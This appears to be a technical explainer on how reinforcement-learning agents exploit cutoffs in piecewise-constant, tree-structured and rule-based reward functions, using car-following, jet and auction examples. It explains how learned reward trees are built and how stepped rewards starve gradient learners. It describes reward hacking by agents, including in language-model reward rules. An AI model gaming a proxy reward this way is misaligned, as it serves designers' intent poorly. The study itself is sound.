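# How agents exploit cutoffs in tree-structured and rule-based reward functions

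## Rewards made of regions and cutoffs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. Everything outside the agent is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, picks an action, and receives a number, the reward, that guides its learning. For a self-driving car, the state might be its speed and its distance to the car ahead, and an action might be braking or accelerating. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function is the formula that computes the reward from states and actions.

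The total reward over an episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish, is the return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the agent's goal as choosing the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, and E is the average over randomness in the environment and the policy. Many set-ups also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward h steps ahead by γ^h, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. With or without discounting, the agent tries to maximize its long-run total, so an effective agent weighs the value of an action, not just its immediate reward, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out. A car will therefore brake now, despite a lower immediate reward, if braking leads to high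 enough rewards over the rest of the trip.

The reward is a stand-in for what the designer wants. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the designer gives the agent a goal only indirectly, by writing a reward function and relying on the agent to reach the goal by maximising it. To get an agent through a maze quickly, for instance, a designer can give it a reward of −1 per time step, or +100 for reaching the exit and −10 for hitting an obstacle. In both cases, the designer assumes, without a guarantee, that the highest-scoring behaviour will be the intended one.

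For this reason, Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, distinguish the "fitness" F, the true quality of a stretch of behaviour, from the reward R, which they call "a mere proxy". F is the designer's objective, but the agent never sees it and trains only on R.

### One fixed reward per region

Many reward functions change gradually. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023), a simulated jet must join another jet in formation, and the hand-written reward falls steadily as the distance between them grows. A learner can therefore approach the target by trying small changes and keeping those that increase the reward.

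A piecewise-constant reward has no such slope. It divides all possible situations into regions and pays one fixed amount throughout each:

R(x) = Σ_l r_l · 1[x in region l]

Here x is the situation, described by features such as gap and speed, and r_l is the reward for region l. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. George (2023), in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, uses this formula for decision trees in general and requires that the regions never overlap and together cover every possible x. Exactly one bracket therefore equals 1 for any x, and the sum equals the reward for the region containing x.

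The return takes a simple form too. Bewley and Lecue point out that, without discounting, it depends only on how many time steps the agent spends in each region:

Return = Σ_l r_l · n_l

where n_l is the number of steps in region l. Suppose a drive of 100 steps spends 70 in a region that pays 10 and 30 in a region that pays nothing. Its return is 700. The order of the steps makes no difference, and neither does the car's position inside each region, whether in the middle or a hair from the border. Any difference between two drives that leaves these counts alone is invisible to the agent, however much the designer may care about it.

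### A car following another car

A car follows another on an open road. The designer wants it to keep enough room to stop safely if the car in front brakes, without dawdling. The designer writes a rule that pays 10 at each step if the gap is at least 30 m and nothing otherwise. As a tree, the rule has one test and two leaves:

```
Is the gap at least 30 m?
├─ yes → reward 10
└─ no  → reward 0
```

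The cutoff is 30 m, the value at which the test's result changes. The jump is 10, the difference in reward between the two sides of the cutoff. Each extra metre of gap also reduces the reward by 1 through lost progress, so the jump can offset at most ten extra metres.

The progress cost slopes, and only the gap rule is piecewise constant. Hand-written rewards often mix the two in this way. In another of the jet tasks of Bewley, Lawry and Richards, called Chase, the agent must pursue an erratically moving aircraft, and the reward is:

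R = −( |distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll + 100 × [altitude < 50] )

The first three terms change gradually. The last is a rule with a cutoff at altitude 50, where the reward jumps by as much as the penalty for being 100 units from the ideal distance.

A 30 m gap is not equally safe at all speeds. At 15 m/s (54 km/h) the car takes two seconds to cover it, and at 30 m/s (108 km/h) only one. The designer might therefore add a test on speed, with a cutoff at 20 m/s:

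```
Is the gap at least 30 m?
├─ yes → Is the speed at least 20 m/s?
│        ├─ yes → reward 5
│        └─ no  → reward 10
└─ no  → Is the speed at least 20 m/s?
         ├─ yes → reward −10
         └─ no  → reward 0
```

On a chart with gap along one axis and speed along the other, the four leaves are four boxes:

| | Speed below 20 m/s | Speed 20 m/s or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gap 30 m or more | 10 | 5 |
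| Gap below 30 m | 0 | −10 |

The second test makes the reward finer but also adds borders. Crossing the gap cutoff is now worth 10 to a slow car and 15 to a fast one. A car with plenty of room gains 5 per step by slowing from 20 m/s to 19.9 m/s, a change that doesn't matter for safety.

Bewley and Lecue's trees use tests of the form "feature d is at least c". Because each test involves only one feature (an "axis-aligned split"), every leaf is a box with as many dimensions as there are features. If no test on the way to a leaf mentions a feature, the box covers that feature's full range. In the two-leaf tree, the region with a reward of 10 includes every gap of 30 m or more, at any speed, including zero.

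Boxes are a poor fit for some requirements. "Keep two seconds behind" means a gap of at least twice the speed. On the chart, that border is a slanted line, which boxes can only approximate with steps. Trees with slanted splits exist, but Bewley, Lawry and Richards reject them because rules that combine several features are far harder to read. A designer can often avoid the problem by testing a new feature, here the gap divided by the speed.

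### Trees and rules as two notations

We can also write the four-box reward as rules. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf becomes one rule, with the tests along the path as its conditions. *FIRE* (2023), a paper on extracting readable rules from tree models, writes such a rule as the leaf's value multiplied by one bracket per condition. The rule for the box with the highest reward is 10 × 1[gap ≥ 30] × 1[speed < 20], which equals 10 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Two levels of tests give four rules, and their sum is the formula for R(x).

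People more often write rules as an ordered list, in which the first rule that applies settles the matter:

```
if gap ≥ 30 and speed < 20   → 10
else if gap ≥ 30             → 5
else if speed < 20           → 0
else                         → −10
```

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, call trees and lists of this kind "in some sense equivalent". Any tree can be rewritten as a list, and any list is a one-sided tree in which a "yes" stops the testing and a "no" leads to the next test. Software routinely converts trees to rules. For example, C4.5, a well-known program for learning trees, turns its finished trees into if-then rules, according to scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* guide.

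The leaves of a tree never overlap, but the rules in a list can, as *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (2023) observes, and then their order matters. A slow car with a wide gap satisfies both of the first two rules above and earns 10 because the rule that gives 10 comes first. If the designer swaps those two rules, no car ever earns 10.

A rule covers only the situations that earlier rules didn't match, so its region isn't always a box. In the list "if gap ≥ 30 and speed < 20 then 10, else 0", the second rule's region is an L on a chart of gap against speed, and a tree needs two leaves to cover it.

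Trees and rule lists can also differ in size. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) compares the two notations for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. A tree L tests deep translates into at most 2^(L−1) rules of length L, so eight rules are enough for a tree four tests deep. A tree of the same depth cannot represent every set of eight such rules, because all its paths must begin with the same test. The two notations can express the same rewards, but one may be much shorter than the other. Only the rewards affect an agent in training, so any problem at a cutoff in a tree also occurs at the same cutoff in an equivalent list.

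### Why designers want them

The main attraction of rewards made of regions and cutoffs is that people can read them. Letham and colleagues illustrate this with a four-line list of rules that predicts who survived the Titanic. It begins "if male and adult then survival probability 21%", then covers third-class and then first-class passengers. The line that produces each prediction is also the reason for it. The usual alternative for a reward function is a neural network, whose thousands or millions of numerical weights don't give a reader such reasons.

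The case is stronger for rewards than for predictions, since the reward determines what the agent will try to do. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) proposes tree rewards partly so that people can spot a misaligned reward by looking at it. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) fitted a reward tree with 17 leaves to comparisons between pairs of simulated flights in the Chase task, using a scoring program in place of human judges. A reader can see that the tree contains the crucial test at an altitude of 50 and that flight below this altitude earns little. The tree also shows that it missed the ideal distance of 20, since the lowest distance in any of its tests is 43.3.

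The team could also trace individual rewards. They printed one flight as a short nested program, with the reward rising over the first 16 time steps as the jet closed in, then dropping sharply when it sank below 50. The low reward for that leaf was based on 30 time steps from four flights. In all 49 comparisons between a flight through this leaf and a flight through its neighbour, the scoring program had rated the flight that stayed out of the leaf higher. Neural networks did somewhat better overall, but the trees came close.

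### Failures at cutoffs and inside regions

The fixed rewards and sharp cutoffs that make these functions easy to read also let an agent exploit them. The gap rule gives no reward at either 12 m or 29 m, so a learner at 12 m gets no signal that dropping back is an improvement. Past the cutoff, a car gains nothing from more room and loses something with every extra metre, so it settles at 30 m or barely beyond. The region with a reward of 10 may also be larger than the designer pictured. In the two-leaf tree, it includes a car parked half a kilometre behind. If a designer rewards crossing a cutoff instead of being past it, a car can close up, drop back and collect the reward again.

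A cutoff exploit is behaviour that earns high reward because of where a border lies or how large a region is, while serving the designer's objective badly. It is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward but poorly on the purpose behind it. Behaviour must meet both parts of the definition to count as a cutoff exploit. Under the two-leaf tree, a car that follows 30 m behind another at 10 m/s has a three-second gap, which would satisfy most designers. At 30 m/s, the same distance gives only a one-second gap, but the car still earns 10 per step, so this is an exploit. The car is exactly on the cutoff in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the designer wanted.

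In the Chase task, the jets stopped at a cutoff without exploiting it. After training on a reward tree, Bewley and colleagues' agent flew just above altitude 50 and broke the limit in only eight of 500 flights (1.6%). The designers had chosen 50 as the safe altitude and set a penalty of 100 below it in their own reward function, so a jet at 51 was acceptable to them, even though on a plot the agent appears to be gaming a threshold. If the safe altitude had really been 80, the same flights under the same reward function would have been exploits.

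## How learned trees get their cutoffs and values

To write the gap rule by hand, a designer has to choose two numbers, 30 m and 10. Experts often can't supply such numbers, even in their own field. A pilot can watch two flights and tell which was better flown without knowing the distance or altitude at which good flying turns bad. In preference-based reward learning, people make this kind of comparison between pieces of behaviour, and a program works out a reward function that fits their answers.

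Bewley and Lecue were the first to learn reward trees from human feedback, according to Bewley, Lawry and Richards. The procedure, which Bewley and colleagues refined later in 2022, has four stages, each of which can introduce errors. It estimates a return for each trajectory (the step-by-step record of one episode), turns those returns into leaf rewards, adds tests to the tree and then prunes the tests that aren't worth keeping.

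### A return for each trajectory

In one experiment by Bewley and Lecue, 62 people watched pairs of short videos side by side and rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the left) to 10 (strongly prefer the right). Each person rated ten pairs per task, for a total of 620 ratings per task, or about an hour of human time in total.

The answers only compare, so the program has to convert them into numbers. The refined version uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

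P(j preferred to i) = 1 / (1 + exp(g_i − g_j))

Here g_i is the estimated return of trajectory i. Two trajectories with equal returns each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 raises the chance to 88%. The program adjusts all the g's to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to people's actual answers. Bewley and Lecue had used a related model, solved by least squares, and Bewley and colleagues found that switching from that approach made little difference.

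These returns have no natural unit or zero point, so the program rescales them to a standard spread and shifts them so that they all have the same sign. If an episode can end early, positive rewards encourage the agent to prolong it, and negative rewards encourage it to finish. Bewley and colleagues therefore chose negative rewards for a landing task, in which the end of the episode usually meant success.

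### A reward for each leaf

People have now judged whole trajectories, but a reward function has to pay for single steps, and nobody recorded which steps made a drive good. Bewley and Lecue assume that every step deserves an equal share. A trajectory with return g_i and T_i steps is then worth g_i / T_i per step. A leaf's reward is the average of these shares over all the recorded steps in it:

r_l = Σ_i n_il · (g_i / T_i) / Σ_i n_il

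where n_il is the number of steps that trajectory i spends in leaf l.

Take the car again, with a single test at 30 m. Leaf A holds the gaps of 30 m or more and leaf B the shorter ones. Three drives of ten steps each have these estimated returns:

| | Estimated return | Return per step | Steps in A | Steps in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 8 | 2 |
| Drive 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 8 |
| Drive 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

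The formula gives:

r_A = (8 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.4 + 0 × 0) / 10 = 0.88

r_B = (2 × 1.0 + 8 × 0.4 + 10 × 0) / 20 = 0.26

With these rewards the three drives score 7.56, 3.84 and 2.60. The order is right, but the scores are closer together than the returns they came from. Leaf B's reward is raised by the two better drives, which passed through it, and leaf A's is lowered by the mediocre drive, which spent two steps there. A car that tailgates for all ten steps scores 2.60, although the one drive that did this had an estimated return of 0.

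If every episode has the same length, B's 0.26 does no harm by itself, because subtracting 0.26 from both leaves would lower every return by 2.6 and leave the best policy unchanged. The best policy depends instead on the jump at the cutoff, which is 0.62 here. If the program had fitted both rewards together by least squares to the three scores of 10, 4 and 0, leaf A would get about 1.26 and leaf B about 0.07, a jump of 1.19. If the car loses 0.8 per step in progress by keeping the wider gap, doing so is worthwhile under the least-squares rewards but not under the averaged ones.

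Bewley and Lecue tried least squares for this stage but gave it up because it produced extreme rewards for leaves that only unusually good or bad trajectories had visited, even if the visit lasted a single step. Averaging avoids this, since no leaf can be worth more per step than the best trajectory that passed through it. It is also fast, because a leaf's reward depends only on the steps inside that leaf. They also tried TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to score individual video-game players from team results, treating leaves as players and trajectories as teams. The rewards looked plausible, but the algorithm would have had to start from scratch for every candidate cutoff, taking seconds each time.

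Giving each step an equal share also assumes that people weigh all steps equally when they judge. Bewley and Lecue concede that this may be a poor assumption, because viewers may give extra weight to the end of a video or to its most intense moments, or judge a driver by what seems about to happen. If a rater marks down a ten-step drive because of a near miss in one step, the formula divides the penalty equally among all ten, including the nine that had nothing to do with it.

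### Choosing the splits

The tree starts as a single leaf. For every leaf, feature and candidate cutoff, the program calculates how much a split there would improve the tree. It makes the best split and repeats the search. The search is greedy, meaning it chooses the split with the largest immediate gain, ignoring its effect on later splits.

Bewley and Lecue measured the gain from a split by how much it reduces variance. Each recorded step's value is its trajectory's return per step (1.0, 0.4 or 0 in the example), and a good split puts steps with similar values in the same leaf. With no split, the squared deviations from the average add up to 5.07. Splitting at 30 m reduces the total to 2.50, with each deviation now measured from its leaf's average. Ordinary regression trees grow in the same way, so fast software for this method already exists.

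The people, though, only said which drive was better, and a split can reduce the variance without predicting any more of their answers correctly. Bewley and colleagues therefore count wrongly predicted preferences:

errors = number of pairs in which people preferred j to i, but the tree's return for j is no higher than for i

With a single leaf, all three drives get the same return, so all three comparisons count as errors. Splitting at 30 m removes all three errors. The aircraft experiments measured the loss from using a learned reward instead of the true one, on a scale where 100% means flying at random. The new criterion cut the median loss from 28% to 12% on one task, from 13% to 4% on another and from 6% to 5% on a third.

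The two criteria can disagree about whether to keep splitting. Suppose the first two drives happened to be in the left lane and the third in the right lane. Splitting leaf B by lane reduces its squared deviations from 1.93 to 0.58, a clear improvement under the variance criterion. The new leaves would give a reward of 0.52 per step for tailgating in the left lane and zero for tailgating in the right. But the tree already predicts every preference correctly, so under the error count it stops growing without splitting by lane.

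The program then prunes the tree by removing tests one at a time until a single leaf remains, and keeps the version with the lowest error plus a fixed penalty per leaf. The number of cutoffs in a learned reward therefore depends partly on the penalty the researchers choose. Bewley and Lecue allowed up to 100 leaves with a penalty of 0.01 each, and found that the final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to the penalty. Bewley, Lawry and Richards kept the limit of 100 and settled on 0.005 after an informal search.

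The whole process can run while the agent trains. The agent practises on the current tree and produces new trajectories, people compare these with older ones, and the program updates the tree. Bewley and Lecue kept extending the existing tree. The later team found that this locked in poor early splits, so it regrew the tree from a single leaf at each update.

### Misplaced cutoffs and thin leaves

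Bewley and Lecue take candidate cutoffs only from values that occur in the recorded trajectories, and the refined version of their method uses the midpoints between neighbouring values. Suppose people want a gap of at least 30 m, and the nearest recorded gaps are 27 m and 38 m. To separate these with a test of the form "gap at least c", the original method must put the cutoff at 38 m and the refined one at 32.5 m. Both cutoffs sort every recorded step as 30 m would, so no check against the same data can reveal the error. But under either cutoff, a car at 31 m gets the reward for tailgating. Denser data shrink the error. In one of Bewley and Lecue's maze runs, the learned borders were at 7.95 and 8.06, and the true ones were both at 8.

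Many cutoffs can also give the same error count, because they put the same drives in the same order. If the cutoff in the three-drive example moved slightly, so that one of the first drive's steps passed from A to B, the scores would become 6.95, 4.10 and 2.95. The error count would still be zero, so the criterion gives no reason to choose one cutoff over the other.

A leaf's reward can also be based on very little data. If a split puts a single step of the best drive in its own leaf, that leaf gets a reward of 1.0, more than A's 0.88. Bewley and colleagues found such a leaf in their tree for the jet-chasing task. It held one time step, from the eighth best of 200 flights, so a distance of more than 73 received that flight's credit, even though the ideal distance was 20.

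Bewley and Lecue calculate a variance for each leaf as a measure of uncertainty, but it doesn't reveal this problem. A leaf with a single step has zero variance because the step can't deviate from its own average. The variance is also zero when all of a leaf's steps come from one trajectory, so the leaves with the least support can look the most certain.

Greedy growth can also miss tests that are useful only together. Suppose people like short gaps at low speed and long gaps at high speed, dislike the other two combinations, and see all four equally often. A test on gap or speed alone leaves the same mix of good and bad driving on both sides. Neither test reduces the error count, so the refined method stops with a single leaf, although two levels of tests would sort everything correctly. Bewley and Lecue's version keeps splitting up to its size limit and might get past this point. One alternative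 is to fit all the tests and leaf values at once, which *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* does with soft tests that blend the leaves.

There are no candidate cutoffs in regions that no trajectory has visited. If no recorded gap exceeds 60 m, the outermost leaf has no upper bound, and a gap of 500 m gets the same reward as one of 60 m.

### Credit for whatever accompanies success

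The lane split is an example of causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes this as a model coming to depend on spurious correlations in its training data, and calls it reward confusion when it happens in reward learning. A well-known case outside reward learning is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so agents trained on it can learn to run right rather than to seek the coin.

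Time-weighted credit can lead to this mistake because the formula measures the average quality of the trajectories that passed through a leaf, not whether passing through it made them good. A situation can also lose credit because failed trajectories spend a long time in it. In Bewley and Lecue's car task, the tree came to reward facing away from the goal, because successful cars had steered around obstacles while many failed cars had driven straight at the goal and got stuck.

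A systematic study by Tien, He and colleagues (2022), *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that irrelevant features, mistakes in people's stated preferences and an incomplete view of the situation can each make the problem worse. Agents trained on a misidentified reward tended to end up in situations that were unlike the training data and had a high learned reward but a low true reward. The risk was greater with larger models, which Bewley and colleagues give as one reason to prune.

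Some confusion is harmless or even useful. The jet-chasing tree tests several features that are not in the true reward function, including whether the jet is closing in on its target. A penalty for moving away may have helped the agent learn.

Every good drive was in the left lane, so more comparisons of the same drives won't fix the lane problem. Adding a good drive in the right lane would help, and asking people for their reasons might too. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people tag their preferences with reasons such as "safety" or "smoothness", and the reward model learns to predict both the tags and the choices. A "safety" tag would be evidence that the lane doesn't explain the preference, but it wouldn't show where the cutoff is.

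### Trees and rules for language models

Li (2025) applied the idea to chatbots by fitting trees to human choices between pairs of answers. A neural network rates each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the tree then tests the differences between the two answers' ratings. A leaf's value is the share of its training pairs in which people preferred the first answer. People judged whole answers and the tree scores whole answers, so there is no credit to divide among steps.

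The splits are still greedy. Li limited the trees to three levels after checking deeper ones on separate data. In one tree, the cutoffs near the top are at helpfulness differences of about ±0.03, while the human ratings behind the scores run from 0 to 4. A small change in a predicted rating can therefore move a pair to another branch, although the tree makes its most confident predictions only for larger differences. The attribute tested first also depends on the judge. It is helpfulness in trees fitted to human choices, but verbosity in the tree fitted to the choices of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model.

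*AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) extracts rules written in words. A language model reasons about examples of human preferences and writes rules that would explain them. During training, another model checks each answer against the rules, and the fraction satisfied is added to an ordinary learned reward. With 20 rules, satisfying any additional rule adds 0.05, so the jumps no longer depend on how much people cared about each rule. Each cutoff lies where the checking model's verdict changes from "no" to "yes". Wang and Xiong nevertheless saw less reward hacking than with a learned reward model.

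### Cutoffs chosen by hand

Designers who write their own rules tend to choose round numbers. In the hand-written rewards that Bewley and his co-authors used as the ground truth to recover, the maze's food region starts at 8, the car earns a bonus within 2 of its goal and the jet's safe altitude is 50. The researchers spent several hours adjusting the jet functions until the behaviour looked reasonable, and they say many alternatives would have been equally reasonable. Other cutoffs come from outside the project. For example, a driving reward can use the legal speed limit, which authorities set with human drivers in mind.

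Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) observe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* that setting the values of a piecewise reward often takes "massive trials", and that drawing the regions is hard when the signals depend on one another. One of their examples is a reward for writing computer programs. It has separate regions for code that doesn't compile and code that crashes, and human experts assign the values.

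Their alternative requires an expert only to rank the signals. For traffic lights, queue length might come first and waiting time second. A tree then compares two trajectories on the top signal and moves to the next one if the difference is within a margin. A neural network learns a reward function from the resulting preferences. Each margin is still a cutoff, which Bukharin and colleagues set to the signal's standard deviation in the collected data. If that is 6 cars, a difference of 7 cars in the queue decides the comparison, but if the difference is 5, the tree moves on to waiting time.

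A hand-picked cutoff doesn't have to fall at or between recorded values, and a hand-picked reward doesn't depend on one lucky time step. But trial and error tests a rule only in situations that agents reach during the trials, so a region no agent visited is as untested as the empty part of a learned leaf. Designers can also reward something that merely accompanies success. For example, a 30 m gap usually goes with safe following in city traffic, so a designer thinking only of city traffic may reward that distance as if it were the goal.

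## No signal inside a region

A car at 12 m gets the same reward as a car at 29 m, whether a person chose the 30 m cutoff or a program learned it. How much trouble this causes depends on how the agent learns. In continuous control, where an action is a number such as a steering angle or a target gap, many agents estimate which change in the action would raise the return, then shift the policy slightly that way. Inside a region, the reward is constant, so it gives no such direction. Some policies stop changing, some drift without improving, and some reach the cutoff if they happen to start near it.

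To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the car picks a target gap once and receives a reward of 10 if the gap is at least 30 m and 0 otherwise.

### A slope of zero, or a false one

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. Deterministic policy gradient methods train such a policy with two neural networks. The actor chooses the action, and the critic estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, give the rule for improving the actor, which in simplified notation is:

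∇J = E[ ∇π(s) × ∂Q/∂a ], with ∂Q/∂a measured at the action the actor now takes

∇J is the direction in which training moves the actor's weights, and ∇π(s) is how the action changes with those weights. The other factor, ∂Q/∂a, is the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action. It is the actor's only information about which actions are better.

In the example, Q equals the reward. Its slope is zero at every gap except 30 m, where the reward jumps and the slope is undefined. With a perfect critic, a car at 29 m would never move, although one more metre would earn it a reward of 10.

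The errors in a real critic can make things worse. Training corrects the critic's values but not its slopes, and a tiny error in value can hide a large error in slope. If the estimate rises by 0.01 over 0.01 m where the true value is flat, it is almost exactly right, but its slope is 1 instead of zero. The actor follows this incorrect slope when it updates its actions.

Na and Lee demonstrate this in a toy problem with a single state and actions between −1 and 1. The reward is 1 if the action falls within a narrow band around 0.5 and zero otherwise. They trained a critic with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the standard deep-learning version of the method. Its estimate varied irregularly across the range of actions, with noisy slopes. Close to a cutoff, a critic's inaccuracy can help, because a network tends to blur the step into a ramp that slopes up toward the higher reward.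 Farther away, any slope in the estimate is an artifact of the fitting.

### Noise turns the step into a ramp

Many agents choose their actions partly at random. Suppose the car aims for an average gap of m, and the actual gap varies around m in a bell curve with standard deviation s. Its expected reward is the jump multiplied by the chance of landing past the cutoff:

J(m) = B · Φ((m − c) / s)

Here B is the jump, c is the cutoff, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. The reward is still a step, but the average reward is now a smooth ramp, with slope:

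dJ/dm = B · φ((m − c) / s) / s

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The agent can estimate this slope without knowing the formula. For each sampled gap m + s·w, where w is the random draw, it multiplies the reward by w/s and averages the results. Samples that fall short contribute zero because their reward is zero. Samples that cross contribute B·w/s, and averaging these contributions over the bell curve gives exactly the slope above.

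With B = 10 and s = 0.5 m, the slope falls off very fast:

| Average gap | Standard deviations short of the cutoff | Chance that one sample crosses | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.5 m | 1 | 1 in 6 | 4.8 |
| 28 m | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.0027 |
| 27 m | 6 | 1 in a billion | 0.00000012 |

Moving from 29.5 m to 27 m divides the slope by about 40 million. On paper it never reaches zero, but the agent has only its samples. At 28 m, the chance that 1,000 samples include at least one crossing is:

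1 − (1 − 0.0000317)^1000 ≈ 3%

In the other 97% of batches, every reward is zero, so the estimated slope is also zero. When a batch contains a crossing, that sample contributes about 84, and the batch's estimate is around 30 times too high. The agent's policy therefore stays the same for many updates and then changes abruptly.

More noise lengthens the ramp. With s = 2 m, a car at 28 m is one standard deviation short of the cutoff, and the slope there is 1.2 instead of 0.0027. But the slope at the cutoff drops from 8.0 to 2.0, and the car needs a larger margin past 30 m to avoid frequently falling short.

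Any other term in the reward can outweigh a signal this weak. Adding back the progress penalty of 1 per metre makes the slope at 28 m almost exactly −1, which pushes the car towards the one ahead. Crossing the cutoff from there would gain 10 and lose only 2, but the slope the cutoff adds is larger than the progress penalty only within about a metre of the cutoff.

### Smoothing inside the learner

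Na and Lee build this kind of noise into DDPG and call the result Soft DDPG. Their method tries 50 randomly perturbed versions of the actor's action, looks up the critic's estimate for each, and moves the actor towards those with higher estimates. Unlike DDPG, it therefore doesn't need the critic to have a meaningful slope. It also perturbs the next action when training the critic, so the critic learns the value of acting with noise.

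They tested the method on simulated robots after replacing the usual smooth rewards with stepped ones. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, earned between 0 and 3 per step depending on which of five speed bands it was in. Ant, a four-legged robot, earned 50 the first time it passed each of six distance markers. These are average scores over five training runs, with standard deviations:

| Task with stepped reward | DDPG | Soft DDPG |
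|---|---|---|
| Ant | 191 ± 60 | 272 ± 6 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,599 ± 350 | 1,698 ± 224 |
| Hopper | 15 ± 4 | 22 ± 9 |
| Walker2d | 13 ± 4 | 80 ± 47 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 10,275 ± 54 | 10,383 ± 3 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 14,679 ± 4,693 | 19,284 ± 58 |
| Humanoid | 580 ± 321 | 144 ± 15 |

Smoothing raised the average in six of the seven tasks, though the gain on HalfCheetah was small compared with the spread between runs. It also helped in three of four additional tasks and made almost no difference in the fourth.

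Humanoid is the exception, where Soft DDPG scored a quarter of what DDPG did. Humanoid's stepped reward was 3 per step for staying upright and nearly still, 20 per step for running upright at a speed above 1.6 for at least six steps in a row, and nothing for speeds in between. This reward may not be the cause of the low score, because Soft DDPG also did far worse than DDPG on Humanoid's original smooth reward (438 against 2,496). The noise may have disturbed Humanoid too much, since Na and Lee chose the amount by testing on Ant, and Humanoid has the most joints to control of the seven robots.

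Na and Lee also prove a limit on how far smoothing can distort the value of a policy:

error ≤ σ√m / (1 − γ) × (L_R + γ·L_P·V_max / 2)

In this formula, σ is the amount of noise, m is the number of controls, γ is the discount factor and V_max is the largest possible value. L_R and L_P limit how fast the reward and the next state can change with the action. The proof assumes that the reward is Lipschitz, meaning that changing the action by d never changes the reward by more than L_R·d, for some finite L_R.

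A step breaks this assumption. Going from 29.99 m to 30.01 m changes the reward by 10 over 0.02 m, so L_R would have to be at least 500. The same change over 0.0002 m would require at least 50,000, and no finite L_R is large enough for every distance. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover stepped rewards like the ones in the experiments. Under the gap rule, the true reward at exactly 30 m is 10 and the smoothed reward is 5, however small the noise. Less noise narrows the zone where the two differ, but the largest difference is always half the jump.

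### Flat reward and flat value

A flat reward can sometimes still give an agent a reason to prefer one position over another, because a position that gives no reward now may be closer to one that gives reward later.

Suppose the car can widen its gap by 1 m per step, earns 10 on every step from 30 m onwards, and discounts with γ = 0.9. Leaving lost progress aside, a car that heads straight for the cutoff from k metres short has a discounted return of 100 × 0.9^k:

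| Gap now | Reward now | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 0 | 15 |
| 20 m | 0 | 35 |
| 29 m | 0 | 90 |

The reward is flat from 12 m to 29 m, but the value climbs steadily, so an agent that knew these values would know which way to go. But it can learn them only from experience. Until the car crosses the cutoff, every return it has recorded is zero, so the agent has no reason to estimate any value above zero. After the first crossing, a learner that updates each value from the next one raises only its estimate for 29 m. The second crossing raises the estimate for 28 m, and the estimate for 12 m doesn't rise until the 18th. Methods that update the estimates for a whole trip at once are faster, but they also need a first crossing.

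The slope in value also depends on position carrying over from one step to the next. A car at 29 m is still near the cutoff a moment later. In an auction, a bidder who narrowly loses one round is no better placed for the next than one who bid nothing. Later rounds may be worth a lot, but they are worth the same after any losing bid, so the value is flat too.

### Zero collapse

An agent can also lose the signal after finding it. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained agents to bid in simulated auctions for advertising space. Each episode had five auctions against a rival who always bid 5. The higher bid won and the winner paid its own bid, so the cutoff for winning was 5. Each win was worth 10, paid at the end of the episode, and losing every auction earned zero. An agent that always bid barely above 5 would make a profit of nearly 5 per auction, or nearly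 25 per episode.

The agents started with an average bid of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, well inside the winning region. A bid of 10 breaks even, and lowering it increases profit until the bid falls below 5. The learning signal therefore pushes bids down toward 5, below which there is no signal.

Kumar and colleagues compared REINFORCE with an actor-critic. REINFORCE makes each sampled action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. They ran it with and without a baseline, an estimate of the average return that the method subtracts to steady its updates. The actor-critic relies on a critic's estimates instead of complete returns. They ran each setting three times, with 500 epochs per run and 50 episodes per epoch.

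| Learner | Learning rate | Outcome of the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, with or without a baseline | 10⁻⁷ | All improved briefly, then collapsed to near zero |
| | 10⁻⁶ | Two collapsed early and one stayed low |
| | 10⁻⁵ | None reached a meaningful reward |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁹ | Slow learning, no collapse within 500 epochs |
| | 10⁻⁸ | All improved substantially, then collapsed |
| | 10⁻⁷ | All collapsed much earlier |

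While the agent is winning, its samples differ in profit, so it can learn from them. But one slightly oversized update can move most of its bids below 5, where the return is zero. REINFORCE without a baseline multiplies each update by the return, so the policy then stops changing. Suppose the average bid has fallen to 4.5 and the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.1, the minimum in this set-up. A winning bid is then at least five standard deviations above the average, and the chance of even one among the 125,000 bids in a full run is about 3.5%.

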